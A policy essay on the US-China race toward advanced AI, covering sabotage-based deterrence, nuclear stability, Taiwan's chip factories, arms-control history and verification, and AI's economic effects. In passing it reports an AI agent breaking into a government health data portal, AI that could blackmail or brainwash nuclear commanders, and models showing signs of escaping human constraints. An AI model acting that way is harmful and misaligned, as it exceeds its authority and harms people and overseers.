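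A security dilemma arises when one state's efforts to feel safer alarm another. It is hardest to escape when neither state can tell whether the other's steps are defensive. *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025) discusses how AI could create this problem. It collects five essays for RAND and Perry World House, a research centre at the University of Pennsylvania.

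Governments can count a rival's missiles, but as Sarah Kreps notes, much of an AI system's strength lies in data and private code. Satellite images can show roughly how much capacity a data centre has, but not whether its chips are used to serve customers or design weapons, or how good the algorithms are. DeepSeek's R1 surprised senior American officials in January 2025, though the US government had been following China's chip supply for years.

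AI progress can also be sudden. Miles Brundage, who used to lead policy research at OpenAI, argues that the United States and the Soviet Union had a long time to work out how to deter each other, whereas the balance in AI could change within weeks or months. A country that falls behind in tanks can build more, but it might never catch up with a rival whose AI kept improving itself. A government that believed this might attack while it still could.

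Brundage also worries about a "flash war", in which automated systems react to each other faster than people can intervene, as trading programs did in the stock market's "flash crash" of 2010. Karl Mueller of RAND thinks there is strong historical evidence that wars don't start by accident. That evidence comes from wars that people decided to fight, so it is less reassuring about weapons that respond without a human decision.

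Mueller says leaders launch a deliberate attack only if they have a motive and believe force will work with acceptable losses. Their beliefs about AI matter more than its actual capabilities. An unfounded fear could start a war, though Rendall and colleagues add that leaders who dismiss superintelligence as science fiction are less likely to fight over it.

China may have a good reason not to attack. Mueller suggests that it might let the Americans go first, copy what works and try to put it to better use. Sabotage would then destroy something China hoped to learn from. This fits what Chinese companies have done so far with distillation and rented chips. But the more completely Washington closes those routes, the less China would lose by disrupting American AI.

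Delaney points out in *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* (ASI is artificial superintelligence) that Russia may have more reason than China to resort to sabotage, because it has little hope of competing in AI. A policy that deterred China could therefore still provoke Russia.

### Could AI defeat a nuclear deterrent?

A country with a decisive strategic advantage would almost certainly prevail against any adversary, but Delaney points out that it might still suffer heavy losses. For example, the United States might be sure of defeating China and still lose several cities.

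Nuclear weapons are the main obstacle to a decisive advantage. A state has a secure "second strike" if enough of its weapons would survive an attack to destroy the attacker's cities. Aschenbrenner and others fear that advanced AI could take away this ability. James Fearon, a political scientist at Stanford University, replies in the RAND collection that the weaker state would have too many ways to respond.

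| How AI might defeat a deterrent | Countermeasures in Fearon's essay |
|---|---|
| Finding and destroying submarines, mobile launchers and bombers all at once | Decoys, bombers that stay in the air, submarines in large lakes such as Superior or Baikal |
| Shooting down every missile | Missiles that change course at random, nuclear torpedoes, small bombs smuggled into the enemy's country in advance |
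| Disabling command systems by cyberattack | Systems with no connection to outside networks, printed code tables known only to sender and receiver |

Fearon's best argument is that a disarming strike requires thousands of things to go right the first time, and nobody can rehearse it. If the strike had 1,000 independent steps, each 99.9% reliable, all of them would work only about 37% of the time. At 99.99% each, all of them would work about 90% of the time, which still leaves a one-in-ten chance that something survives to retaliate.

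He also argues that wealth doesn't overcome a nuclear deterrent. North Korea has 7% of America's population and a tiny economy, but its nuclear weapons make it very dangerous to invade. An AI-driven economic boom would not change that, so he sees little reason to panic about which country has one first.

This argument is convincing for early superintelligence, but less so for the far more capable systems that Aschenbrenner imagines. Decades of experience suggest that nuclear deterrence is durable, whereas the limits of future AI are a matter of engineering judgement. Fearon admits that he has no answer to an AI that could brainwash or blackmail the people who control nuclear weapons. He also says that the countermeasures would take time, and that how long they took would depend on politics and organisation.

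His reply doesn't show that the pursuit of dominance is safe, either. If AI made a first strike even somewhat more likely to succeed, he expects the weaker side to add weapons or change how it deploys them, which could be dangerous in itself. Bombs hidden in an enemy's cities would preserve deterrence, but few people would call the result stable. In a crisis, each side might also fear that the other was about to strike first. So a country could face many of the dangers of seeking a decisive advantage without ever obtaining one.

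### Deterring the bid by threatening sabotage

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025), in *Superintelligence Strategy*, propose to use a rival's fear to keep the peace. Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, a research nonprofit, Eric Schmidt is a former chief executive of Google, and Alexandr Wang founded the data company Scale AI. They call their idea mutual assured AI malfunction, or MAIM, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, set out the reasoning again and answer critics. It runs roughly as follows:

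1. A state that alone controlled superintelligence could invent weapons faster than anyone else and might overcome nuclear deterrence.
2. The likeliest way to get there is an "intelligence recursion", in which AI systems do all the research on their successors. It could give one state dominance or end in loss of control, and rivals would suffer in both cases.
3. No promise of peaceful intentions would reassure those rivals, so they would try to stop the project.
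4. They could probably do it. Frontier data centres are enormous and give off too much heat to bury easily, security at most companies is poor, and the best chips depend on a fragile supply chain.
5. A state that expects sabotage has less reason to make the attempt.

Sabotage could start with cyberattacks and, if they failed, escalate to damaging power lines or even missile strikes. To make this less dangerous, supporters want governments to explain in advance what they would attack and why, to keep talking, and to develop ways to inspect each other's projects. They also want data centres built far from cities, so that an attack would kill fewer people.

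The threat of sabotage mostly puts a country's AI project at risk, whereas nuclear deterrence threatens a country with much worse than losing whatever it was trying to gain. Iskander Rehman and his RAND colleagues, whom Hendrycks and Khoja quote, object that a state would lose about as much by giving up the project voluntarily, so a determined state may as well try.

If, to use invented numbers, dominance is worth 100 to a government and rivals stop 90% of attempts through sabotage, an attempt is worth 10 on average before subtracting the money spent and the damage suffered. The threat of sabotage works only if those two come to more than 10. If rivals stop only half of all attempts, the total must exceed 50. The damage wouldn't be trivial, since frontier data centres also serve paying customers, but sabotage has to be reliable to deter a government that badly wants to win.

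Hendrycks and Khoja reply that the scheme would be useful even against a state that kept pursuing dominance. The state would have to spend heavily on protection and would have reason to avoid the riskiest methods, and its refusal to negotiate would reveal its intentions. This is a decent argument that sabotage could slow a bid for dominance, but a weaker one that states would not attempt it.

*Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (AI Frontiers, 2025) gives the fullest version of the objection that states may not know when to act against a rival's AI project. The United States might see China stockpiling chips for a national cloud service, mistake it for a superintelligence project and attack. It might also miss a new algorithm that needed few chips. About a dozen American laboratories are developing frontier models, so China has many places to watch. Spies who learn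 of a rival's progress can also steal its methods.

Hendrycks and Khoja answer that poor information would make any race to superintelligence dangerous, with or without their scheme, and that the scheme at least encourages inspections. They are right that the problem comes from poor information. But a government that has prepared sabotage and promised to use it has more ways to act on a mistake, so without inspections the scheme could make false alarms more harmful.

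*Superintelligence Strategy* treats intelligence recursion as the activity most worth stopping. David Abecassis of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that studies the risks of superintelligence, argues that this stage could last only days or weeks, too little time for rivals to respond. Hendrycks and Khoja say most projections put it at months to years, which would leave plenty of time.

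Slow progress makes it harder to tell when a leader has crossed the line, though. Delaney expects that a leader could add computing capacity and automation in small steps, none of which would obviously justify an attack. METR's finding that Anthropic's models were improving nearly twice as fast with AI help suggests that this gradual approach has begun. People still do part of the work, so this is not yet fully recursive self-improvement, but there is no agreement on how small their part may become.

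Hendrycks and Khoja think a vague red line can still deter. They note that no cyberattack has taken down the American power grid, although the US government has never said exactly how it would respond to one. The comparison only partly works, because everyone would notice a national blackout, while outsiders may not notice when a laboratory automates the last tenth of its research.

Delaney estimates a 70% chance that China would expect to lose nearly all its power if the United States alone built superintelligence. He estimates a 60% chance that, if China expected this, its sabotage would delay American AI by at least six months, and a 60% chance that the United States would then back down. Multiplying the three gives his estimate of about 25% that the scheme would work roughly as its supporters describe.

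The same numbers imply about a 17% chance that China's sabotage succeeds and the United States refuses to back down. That 17% includes the cases most likely to end in war, though in some others American companies might just carry on in better-protected data centres. These numbers are one researcher's guesses, but they still show that sabotage could be effective without being stabilising.

**What if AI projects become harder to attack?** A company might spread training across many sites or move it into hardened underground ones. Hendrycks and Khoja think this would be slow and expensive enough to make the company less competitive. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum warn that if AI projects did become very resistant to cyberattack and other sabotage, the only deterrent left would be the threat of missile strikes, which would be dangerously unstable. They also doubt that deterrence could permanently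 stop AI progress rather than slow it.

This puts the scheme at odds with ordinary security policy. Better protection against spies and criminals also blocks the mildest form of sabotage, which gives a frightened rival a reason to consider more harmful action.

History is only a partial guide to whether states would attack. Hendrycks and Khoja compare sabotage of AI to American efforts to stop Iran's nuclear programme, but Iran had no nuclear weapons to retaliate with. In the early 1960s American officials considered attacking China's nuclear facilities before it had a bomb, and decided against it. Nuclear-armed rivals have so far avoided major direct wars with each other. These cases suggest that China and the United States would hesitate before bombing each other's data centres. They are much less informative about cyberattacks, which both countries already use.

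### When superiority might keep the peace

The opposing view is that weakness invites attack. Azerbaijan's early use of drones helped it conquer Nagorno-Karabakh, a territory it had long disputed with Armenia, and drones also helped Ukraine hold back Russia. These cases, both cited by Fearon, suggest that new military technology can tempt an attacker or stop one, depending on who uses it better. An attack on Taiwan would look more promising to Beijing if China were first to use AI to aim its missiles much more accurately, while an American lead in the same technology could make an attack look hopeless.

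This is a good argument for not falling behind, but a weaker one for overwhelming superiority, since a country can defend its allies without threatening its rival's survival. Fearon guesses that AI would favour defenders on the battlefield, because attacking troops have to cross open ground, where they are exposed to better sensors and weapons. If he is right, a country that is level with its rival can get much of AI's deterrent value.

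The years from 1945 to 1949, when only the United States had nuclear weapons, are the nearest thing to a test of overwhelming superiority. Neither the United States nor the Soviet Union attacked the other, but the American monopoly didn't prevent the Soviet blockade of West Berlin in 1948 or a Soviet bomb the next year. Supporters of an American lead in AI can fairly say that the monopoly didn't cause a war. However, the Soviet Union could do little about it except build its own bomb, whereas China could try to disrupt American data centres.

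Kreps makes a different case for speed. She thinks the most dangerous time is the period before AGI, when governments know something important is coming but can't tell how close their rivals are. The United States and the Soviet Union went through a similar period from 1945 to 1962, with crises in Berlin, Korea and Cuba. Reaching AGI sooner would leave less time for mistakes, and AGI might then help leaders predict how an opponent would react to sanctions or a blockade, for example.

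Kreps's argument depends on two assumptions. The first is that full AGI is 15 to 30 years away, so speeding up could remove many years of uncertainty. Brundage expected AI to do almost all economically valuable computer work by the end of 2027, and if he is even roughly right, speeding up could shorten the wait only a little. The second is that governments can see enough of each other's progress to update their expectations. Companies already make that difficult by keeping some models private, and a government trying to guard a lead would probably want its companies to hide more. Her essay therefore supports fast, visible progress but gives little support to racing ahead in secret.

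A country could also prepare to survive a rival's success instead of trying to prevent it. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) recommends that the United States make its AI industry harder to disrupt and prepare to counter an adversary's new AI weapons, whoever reaches AGI first. If both governments believed they could survive coming second, neither would have much reason to attack. The strategy would not help if a decisive strategic advantage were possible, because no preparation would then be enough.

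### Taiwan's factories

TSMC, which makes Nvidia's chips, does most of its advanced manufacturing in Taiwan, a self-governing island that China claims. People often describe the factories as a restraint on war, since fighting could destroy chips that the American and Chinese economies both need. But they are also an obvious target, and Mueller includes chip plants among the places a state might attack to hold back a rival's AI. China could also stop their exports with a blockade, without attacking the plants.

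The effect on AI would build gradually because chips already in American data centres would keep working. After a year without new chips, the United States would have roughly 40% of the compute it would otherwise have had, assuming its capacity would have kept growing 2.5-fold a year. That slightly overstates the loss, since TSMC has begun making advanced chips in Arizona.

The better export controls work, the fewer new Nvidia chips China would lose if Taiwan's factories stopped. It would keep its small supply of Huawei chips, which SMIC makes on the mainland. If the controls kept Taiwan's best chips out of Chinese hands, the factories would mainly protect an American lead. China would still have strong reasons not to attack Taiwan, including the risk of nuclear war and the loss of ordinary chips for phones and cars.

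War over Taiwan could also begin for reasons unrelated to AI, and Mueller expects that the United States or China might then attack the other's AI industry to weaken it. Building more factories outside Taiwan would make the United States less vulnerable to such a war. But it would also give Americans one less reason to defend the island, and China might notice this.

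## Whether a lead helps or hinders agreement with a rival

Anthropic argues in *2028* that the United States can bargain best over AI when it is far ahead. Aschenbrenner similarly argues that the United States should win a large lead in superintelligence first, then offer China a deal. Chinese officials and several Chinese scholars reply that chip controls and talk of winning destroy the trust any deal needs. No two countries have yet negotiated serious limits on AI, so the closest test is the history of nuclear weapons.

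### Nuclear talks, from monopoly to parity

In June 1946, when only the United States had atomic bombs, its delegate Bernard Baruch presented a plan to the United Nations. An international authority would own or manage every dangerous nuclear activity, including uranium mining. It could inspect any country, and no great power could veto the punishment of a violator. The United States would give up its bombs once the system was working.

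Five days later the Soviet Union proposed the opposite order, with the bombs destroyed first and controls to follow. Under the American plan it would have opened its territory and abandoned its bomb project while the United States still had the weapons and the knowledge to make more. The UN's atomic energy commission backed Baruch's plan by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining, but Moscow could block it in the Security Council. The Soviet Union tested its own bomb in August 1949.

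The American nuclear monopoly was not enough to produce an agreement. This doesn't prove that a monopoly prevents one, because Stalin might have refused any plan that let in foreign inspectors. Aschenbrenner's deal has a similar weakness, because it would require China to accept limits while the United States kept its advantage.

| Proposal | Balance at the time | How each side could check | Outcome |
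|---|---|---|---|
| Baruch Plan, 1946 | American monopoly | International ownership and inspection | Failed |
| Partial test ban, 1963 | United States far ahead in warheads | Detection from outside the country | Signed |
| SALT I, 1972 | Near parity | Satellites | Signed |
| INF Treaty, 1987 | Near parity overall, Soviet Union ahead in this class | Inspectors on site | Signed |

Rivals can reach an agreement even when one has a large lead. In 1963, the United States had more than six times as many warheads as the Soviet Union when the two countries and Britain signed a treaty banning nuclear tests in the air, in space and under water. They left out underground tests because Washington wanted seven inspections a year on Soviet soil and Moscow would allow no more than three. The Cuban missile crisis of the previous autumn had badly frightened both governments, and that probably mattered more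 than the number of warheads.

The Soviet Union had caught up in missiles by the time SALT I froze the number of long-range missile launchers in 1972. A companion treaty restricted missile defences. President Nixon had pushed an American missile defence system through the Senate partly as a bargaining chip, which worked because he was willing to give most of the system up.

A country that is ahead may refuse a limit it will want once its rival catches up. SALT I, for example, did not limit missiles that carry several warheads each. The United States was ahead in these missiles and saw little reason to stop. The Soviet Union deployed its own within a few years, and over the next decade both arsenals grew by thousands of warheads. Henry Kissinger, who had negotiated the agreement, later said he wished he had thought harder about the consequences.

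**The 1987 INF Treaty is the best evidence for bargaining from strength.** In the late 1970s the Soviet Union began deploying a new missile that could reach all of Western Europe. In 1979 NATO decided to station 572 American missiles there while also offering talks. When the first American missiles arrived in 1983, Soviet negotiators walked out. Four years later the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to destroy all their ground-launched intermediate-range missiles, 846 of them American and 1,846 Soviet.

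Without the American missiles, Moscow would have had little reason to give up its own. But the treaty also depended on a new Soviet leader, Mikhail Gorbachev, and the United States had started from behind in this class of weapon. Its build-up removed a Soviet advantage, and Washington then traded the new missiles away. The episode is therefore a stronger argument for matching a rival than for staying far ahead.

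### What carries over to AI

China's record on nuclear weapons gives some support to the view that a large lead discourages the trailing country from negotiating. In 2020 a senior Chinese arms control official said that China would gladly join talks on reductions if the United States cut its arsenal to China's level. China has since roughly doubled its own arsenal. In November 2026 Trump, Xi Jinping and Vladimir Putin promised a dialogue on nuclear risks, but their declaration contained no new arms control agreement, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026).

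This roughly matches Stafford and Trager's model, in which a deal can prevent a race only if the gap is neither too large nor too small. But a handful of treaties is too few to establish a general rule, particularly because leaders and crises also changed along with the balance of weapons.

The biggest difference from nuclear arms control is time. SALT I took two and a half years to negotiate, and the INF Treaty took six from the first talks. Most estimates of the American lead in AI are between three and nine months. Even a 24-month lead, the top of Anthropic's range, would have ended before the SALT I negotiations did. A lead has to outlast the negotiation to serve as leverage, because otherwise the other side can wait until it catches up.

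AI is also a commercial product, so limiting it would cost both countries sales and growth. Limits on hydrogen bombs had no economic cost because the bombs had no commercial market.

Agreement on AI is easier in one respect, because no government wants AI to take over. The computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton, in a programme by China's state broadcaster CCTV, compared the situation to the 1950s, when the superpowers could cooperate to prevent nuclear war because neither wanted one. A state that fears losing control of its own AI systems gains something from limits even if it is behind, which was hardly true of the Soviet Union in 1946.

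### The talks of 2026

American and Chinese officials first met to discuss AI in Geneva in May 2024. That November President Biden and Xi agreed that humans should keep control of decisions to use nuclear weapons. Trump and Xi revived the talks in Beijing in May 2026 by agreeing to a dialogue on AI between their governments, according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026).

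The American lead may have helped to bring this about. A contributor to DigiChina's *What Trump and Xi achieved in Beijing, and what they left unresolved* wrote that Beijing had begun to fear that American companies would develop powerful cyber tools, keep them from China and leave Chinese networks exposed. That fear gave Beijing "a real incentive" to support a protocol on misuse and crisis communication. Only a month before the summit, Anthropic had announced Mythos Preview, which fits that description well.

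This supports Anthropic's position, but the same forum contains evidence for another explanation. DigiChina also records that Washington had relaxed controls on the H200 and mid-range chips, while China had suspended its export controls on rare earths, metals that many high-technology industries need. China may have entered talks because it was worried, because it was getting something, or both.

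The United States has its own reasons to talk. Former American officials told Chow (2026, *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests*) that the meetings offer a view of China's advances and weaknesses. China can presumably work this out too, so it has a reason to send careful people who say little.

China's commerce ministry called Amodei's September 12 proposal to slow AI down "further proof that the US is pursuing technological hegemony in AI", Stan reports. Foreign ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun said that fear-mongering and confrontation would only hamper global governance.

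In *US AI race mind-set, fearmongering over China risk fragmenting global governance* (Chen, 2026), Xin Qiang of Fudan University said that a winner-takes-all approach would make common rules harder to build, and that governance should not lock in anyone's existing advantage. Xiang Ligang, a Chinese commentator on technology policy, objected that Amodei accepted the need for China's cooperation while openly seeking to widen the American lead over it.

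Xiang's objection is a good one. A slowdown that preserves the gap would make China safer but also keep it in second place, and Amodei's critics in Beijing noticed that disadvantage first. But these remarks appeared in the Global Times, a Communist Party newspaper that chooses which experts to quote, and China would oppose chip controls whatever their effect on safety talks.

Beijing's conduct was milder than its language. Later that month the two countries held their first AI dialogue within the trade consultations, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI, to maintain close communication* (2026). Xi then spent three days in Washington. Fortune's *China and the U.S. agree to set up a new AI safety channel* (2026) reports that the two governments agreed to create a channel for AI-related incidents, hold an AI dialogue in November and sign a memorandum on crisis communications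 between their militaries.

In ABC News' *Is the world safer from AI risk after the Trump-Xi summit?* (2026), Sarah Kreps said that the United States and China both want to avoid a catastrophe but also value AI for competition, which makes it "very difficult to take aggressive action together". Three days after the summit, China's foreign ministry repeated that the United Nations should be the main channel for AI governance, according to Xinhua's *China is willing to maintain exchanges with U.S. through inter-governmental dialogue* (2026).

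In November, Scott Bessent, the US treasury secretary, told an American audience that a new round of AI talks had begun, according to the Russian state agency Sputnik. On November 16, the Commerce Department tightened the rules on rented chips. The same day, Chinese foreign ministry spokeswoman Mao Ning objected to "closed and exclusive" small circles in AI after the United States and nine other countries signed a declaration, the Chinese site Sina reported.

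Trump and Xi still met in Shenzhen three days later. EconoTimes reports that Xi asked for coordination against AI security risks, while Trump opposed global regulation that could control or stifle AI. The Chinese account of the meeting described no specific safety mechanism.

The next day Bessent announced that the leaders had agreed that military decisions using AI should involve humans. He said no major military action should begin without a person taking part, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). This is broader than the 2024 statement, which covered only nuclear weapons. But *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) reported that a week later neither government had explained how the agreement would work.

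| What they agreed | What has happened since |
|---|---|
| May: an AI dialogue between governments | A first session took place within the September trade talks |
| September: a channel for AI incidents | In early October Kevin Rudd, head of the Asia Society, understood that it was running; in November Bessent said the two sides were still setting it up |
| September: another dialogue in November | Bessent said a new round had begun; neither side's account of Shenzhen reports a result from it |
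| September: a memorandum on military crisis communications | The two sides agreed to sign one; the Chinese statement gave few details |
| November: humans involved in military decisions | No published procedure |

Trump and Xi expect to meet again in Miami in mid-December, and their trade truce lasts until January 10, 2027, according to Ng's *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (2026).

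Also in November, Qiushi, the Communist Party's theory journal, published the essay *What practical challenges does global AI governance face?* It warned that frontier models already show signs of escaping human constraints and that an intelligence explosion could threaten human survival. Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment called this the strongest language on existential risk in such an authoritative Chinese outlet, according to *Trump on superintelligence*, a post on the forum LessWrong. The essay isn't policy, but Qiushi is written mainly for party officials, so the warning is harder to dismiss as diplomacy than a summit speech would be.

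The events of these months fit neither side's theory very well. China kept meeting American officials while Washington tightened chip controls. The American lead did not produce limits either, partly because the American president did not use it to seek any. China, the country behind, called for coordination in Shenzhen, while the United States resisted rules.

Xi's request cost him little, of course. He could ask for coordination in general terms without offering to restrain a single Chinese developer.

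### What an agreement would have to verify

A channel for reporting incidents needs the least verification, because each side promises only to warn the other. But a side can only warn of an incident it knows about. In June 2026 an OpenAI agent broke into a health data portal belonging to an Australian government institute. OpenAI discovered this only in August and told Australia on September 10, according to CCTV. A hotline between presidents could not have carried a warning before OpenAI discovered the break-in.

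In *The US and China cannot slow the AI race* (University of Technology Sydney, 2026), Marina Zhang and Yuejin Du nevertheless argue for starting with narrow measures. Both countries want to contain AI-enabled cyber incidents before they spread through shared software and supply chains. Doing so doesn't require them to trust each other, share frontier models or slow down. This approach is sensible and resembles the hotline that Washington and Moscow agreed on in June 1963, two months before the test ban, but it doesn't limit the race itself.

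Abiri, writing in the Chinese magazine Caixin, similarly complains that the incident channel helps only after something has gone wrong. He thinks the next subject should be what developers must do before releasing a powerful system.

The promise about military decisions would be very hard to check because, unlike missile silos, which satellites can count, a software update that removed the human from a weapon system could leave no visible sign. Even a human who is present may depend on the machine. CCTV cites a CNN report that American forces prepared to board a merchant ship because of a mistaken AI-assisted intelligence report that it was carrying nuclear material. An officer checked the report just in time, but an officer who approved the boarding without checking would also have complied with the agreement.

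**Limits on training are more promising, because training needs a lot of hardware.** Inspectors would have to know how many advanced chips each country has, where they are and what they are used for. The INF Treaty eliminated 2,692 missiles, and Nvidia makes that many chips about every four hours at the rate Somala and Bye estimate for 2026.

Large data centres are fairly easy to find, but inspectors would have much more trouble telling whether the chips inside are training a forbidden model or answering customers' questions. A developer could keep detailed records of its computing, and inspectors could rerun a random sample of the recorded work on a machine they trust. If the developer had falsified 5% of the records, checking 60 randomly chosen records would uncover at least one false one about 95% of the time (1 − 0.95⁶⁰).

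The arithmetic is encouraging, but it covers only chips that keep records. To rerun the work, inspectors would also need access to code and model weights, which each side wants to hide. The Soviet Union refused inspections for years because it regarded them as spying, and AI inspections could be an effective way to spy. The more a country values its lead, the more it has to lose by letting inspectors in. Secure equipment that reports only whether a rule was broken might solve this, but both governments would have to trust it.

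Hidden chips are the other problem. Suppose a banned model needs 100,000 chips for three months. A government with 10,000 undeclared chips would need 30 months, long enough for spies or defectors to expose it. But training methods improve, and if they cut the compute required by two-thirds each year, roughly the rate at which the cost of training GPT-3 fell, the government could wait a year and then finish in ten months, for a total of 22 months. Negotiators would therefore have to keep lowering the limit.

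Rules on AI that builds better AI would be harder still. Amodei most wants to restrain this kind of progress, but it consists largely of experiments that look like any other computing. An inspector would need to know what the researchers, human or AI, were trying to do.

It would be a mistake to sign an AI agreement before working out how to verify it. The Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention in 1972, then secretly built the largest biological weapons programme in history. The convention had no inspection system. Data centres pose a similar problem because, like biology laboratories, they have mostly legitimate uses.

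### Chip controls as leverage, obstacle and enforcement

Export controls can serve as leverage only if Washington is prepared to relax them. Nixon could use missile defence as leverage in 1972 because he was willing to give up most of it. Amodei wants to keep chips from China because he values the resulting lead in itself, so he can't easily support offering them in exchange for an agreement.

Trump is more willing to trade. AI guardrails and H200 sales were on the agenda in Beijing in May, The Next Web reports. But the trading has been about money and rare earths, and neither government has announced an exchange of chips for safety commitments. The Board of Trade that the two leaders created that month seems to exclude chips and AI, according to the Council on Foreign Relations in *China and the U.S. Agreed to Strategic Stability in Beijing*.

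The leverage may also be shrinking. AsiaOne quotes Bessent as saying that China has placed few orders for the H200 while it builds its own chip industry, though he thinks China is many years behind. If Chinese companies aren't buying the H200, Washington would have to offer a better chip and give up more of its lead.

The controls have so far hindered agreement less than Chinese statements suggest. Beijing sometimes breaks off talks over a grievance. It suspended nuclear arms control talks in July 2024 because of American arms sales to Taiwan, but chips did not lead it to do the same in November 2026. However, hotlines and dialogues require little of a government, which might tolerate the controls while it is only talking, then demand their removal before it accepts inspectors in its data centres.

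The controls also create a more practical difficulty. Verification would begin with each country declaring its chips, and China has many that were smuggled in against American law. The smuggled chips that Nanos and colleagues describe draw more than 1.5 gigawatts, which at 1.5 to 2 kilowatts each, including cooling and networking, implies between 750,000 and a million chips. Their owners have good reason to hide them. An agreement would probably need an amnesty, which the American officials now chasing smugglers would hate.

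Chip controls may be most useful for enforcing an agreement. A few factories make nearly all the best chips, so a supplier could record each one and stop deliveries to a country that broke the rules. Response times could also help to prove where a chip is. Signals can't travel faster than light, so if a chip in a Malaysian data centre responds to a trusted server in Singapore within 10 milliseconds, it must be within 1,500 kilometres of the server, which rules out all of mainland China.

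The threat of a chip cut-off would work only while China needed foreign chips. Huawei still makes far too few to replace them, so the threat is serious, but the pressure would build slowly because existing chips would keep running. If China can't make its own advanced lithography machines until after 2030, negotiators have a few years in which American and allied suppliers could enforce a limit on China.

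China would want a way to enforce the limit on the United States. It could threaten to restrict rare earths again, as it did in 2025, but threatening the whole economy is a crude way to respond to one company's forbidden training run. Outside inspectors in American laboratories would be more precise, but China would be unlikely to accept inspectors chosen by an American company.

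## Whether leading in AI brings public benefits and resilience

The United States has been ahead in AI since the current boom began, but economists have so far found only small effects on its productivity. Critics of supremacy policy think a country gains much more from using a new technology widely than from inventing it first. Supporters answer that the leading country earns more, sells more abroad and gets medical and scientific advances sooner.

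### Ding's argument from history

Jeffrey Ding, who criticised Anthropic's *2028* paper, makes the critics' case most fully in his book *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers*. He explains the rise of great powers through general-purpose technologies, such as electricity, which have uses in almost every industry. These technologies raise productivity over decades, as thousands of ordinary firms learn to use them. In his theory, the country with enough engineers and technicians to help those firms gains most, whether or not it invented the technology. Many other accounts credit a country's hold on a few new industries, which earn high profits until rivals catch up.

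His main cases come from three industrial revolutions:

- France had outstanding scientists in the late eighteenth century, but Britain had more mechanics who could build, adapt and repair iron machinery in many different trades.
- Germany dominated the new chemical industry before the First World War. The United States still became the leading economy, as machine tools and interchangeable parts spread across its factories and its colleges trained large numbers of mechanical engineers.
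- Japanese companies made about half of the world's semiconductors in the late 1980s, and many Americans expected Japan to overtake them. Ding's explanation for why it didn't is that computers spread more widely through the American economy, which had more people trained to use them.

These cases are fairly good evidence that leading in an important industry isn't enough. They are weaker evidence that invention hardly matters, because the United States also invented much of the technology in computing. Japan's property crash and America's huge home market affected the results too.

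According to The Wire China, Ding thinks political leaders are focusing on the wrong things in the AI race. But he also thinks the United States is better than China at spreading key technologies through its economy, so his theory doesn't imply that China will win.

Ding's argument is much stronger against a lead of a few months than against the 12 to 24 months that Anthropic hopes for. Suppose country A gets a new kind of AI six months before country B, but A's firms take ten years to adopt it fully and B's take eight, each at a steady pace. B would overtake A in the share of firms using it two and a half years after A gets it. If benefits are proportional to use, B's cumulative benefit would overtake A's a little before year five. But if A's head start were two years, B would never get ahead, because both would finish adopting in year ten.

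The main objection is that AI may differ from electricity because it can do research. *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy*, a Federal Reserve staff paper (Carollo, Crane and colleagues, 2026), says AI tools already speed up research and development. Its examples include a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about fluid flow equations, and the use of coding tools to build better AI. If each generation of AI helps to build the next, a six-month head start could grow, and the inventor would gain much more than Ding's cases suggest.

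How much more the inventor gains than others depends on what it keeps private. Google DeepMind published the protein structures that its AlphaFold system predicted, so biologists everywhere could use them. A mathematical proof also helps everyone once it is public. But a company that finds a better method for training AI can use it for months before anyone else learns of it. The objection is therefore more convincing for AI research itself than for medicine or mathematics.

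### How widely people use AI

American use of AI is growing quickly, but Carollo and colleagues find that most firms use it only lightly or not at all. Jason Furman, a Harvard economist and former adviser to President Obama, divided firms into three groups in a July 2026 interview with the Chinese business outlet Yicai. Most have not really started to use AI on a large scale. Some have become less productive for now because they are paying people to work out how to use it, without results so far. Perhaps 10% have learned to use it well and made large gains. He added that firms use only a small part of what current models can do.

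China's use of AI is harder to judge. *America's AI Strategy Is Fighting the Last War*, an opinion article in The Cipher Brief, argues that China is probably spreading AI through its economy faster than the United States. It reports that more than 100 million people a day use ByteDance's chatbot Doubao and that users have downloaded Alibaba's Qwen models over 700 million times. But 100 million is only about 7% of China's population, and one developer can download a model many times. The article also notes that China accounts for 54% of the world's new industrial robots, many of which don't depend on advanced AI. None of these figures measures how many Chinese firms have become more productive, so they don't establish which country is ahead in using AI.

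The two governments have different priorities. Osaji (2026) writes in *China Is Running a Different AI Race* that Beijing favours AI systems that are cheap, open-weight and easy to export, because it doubts that the country with the strongest model will necessarily dominate. But Choyleva (2026) argues in *China is betting on spreading AI* that China can pursue the best models and wide use at the same time.

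### What AI has done for the economy

AI has so far affected the American economy most clearly through spending on data centres and a rise in share prices. In *The AI Boom’s Two Engines*, Furman (2026) used the Federal Reserve's economic model to estimate what would have happened if spending on data centres and their equipment had stayed on its earlier trend. By the third quarter of 2026, the extra spending had reached 1.3% of GDP, but imported equipment made up about 1 percentage point of that, and imports don't add to GDP. The extra spending had raised GDP by only about 0.3%, or about 0.6% including the effect of the rise in share prices that came with it.

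Furman's simulation leaves out anything people gain from using AI, so it doesn't show that AI is useless. He thinks AI has begun to raise productivity, but he calls the signs "debatable and not large". In July he told Yicai that AI might have added about half a percentage point to productivity in total since 2019.

Sources disagree about whether AI has already raised productivity. Ma (2026), in *One of Stanford’s original AI gurus says productivity liftoff has begun*, reports the view that productivity growth doubled in 2025 because firms were starting to benefit from earlier investments in AI. CSIS's *America’s Unproven Productivity Boom, and the Cost of Misreading the Data* argues that the boom disappears after adjusting for how intensively firms were using their workers and equipment. Carollo and colleagues find that most of the recent improvement began before generative AI was in wide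 use. Their account seems the safest, since a technology that most firms barely use is unlikely to have transformed the whole economy.

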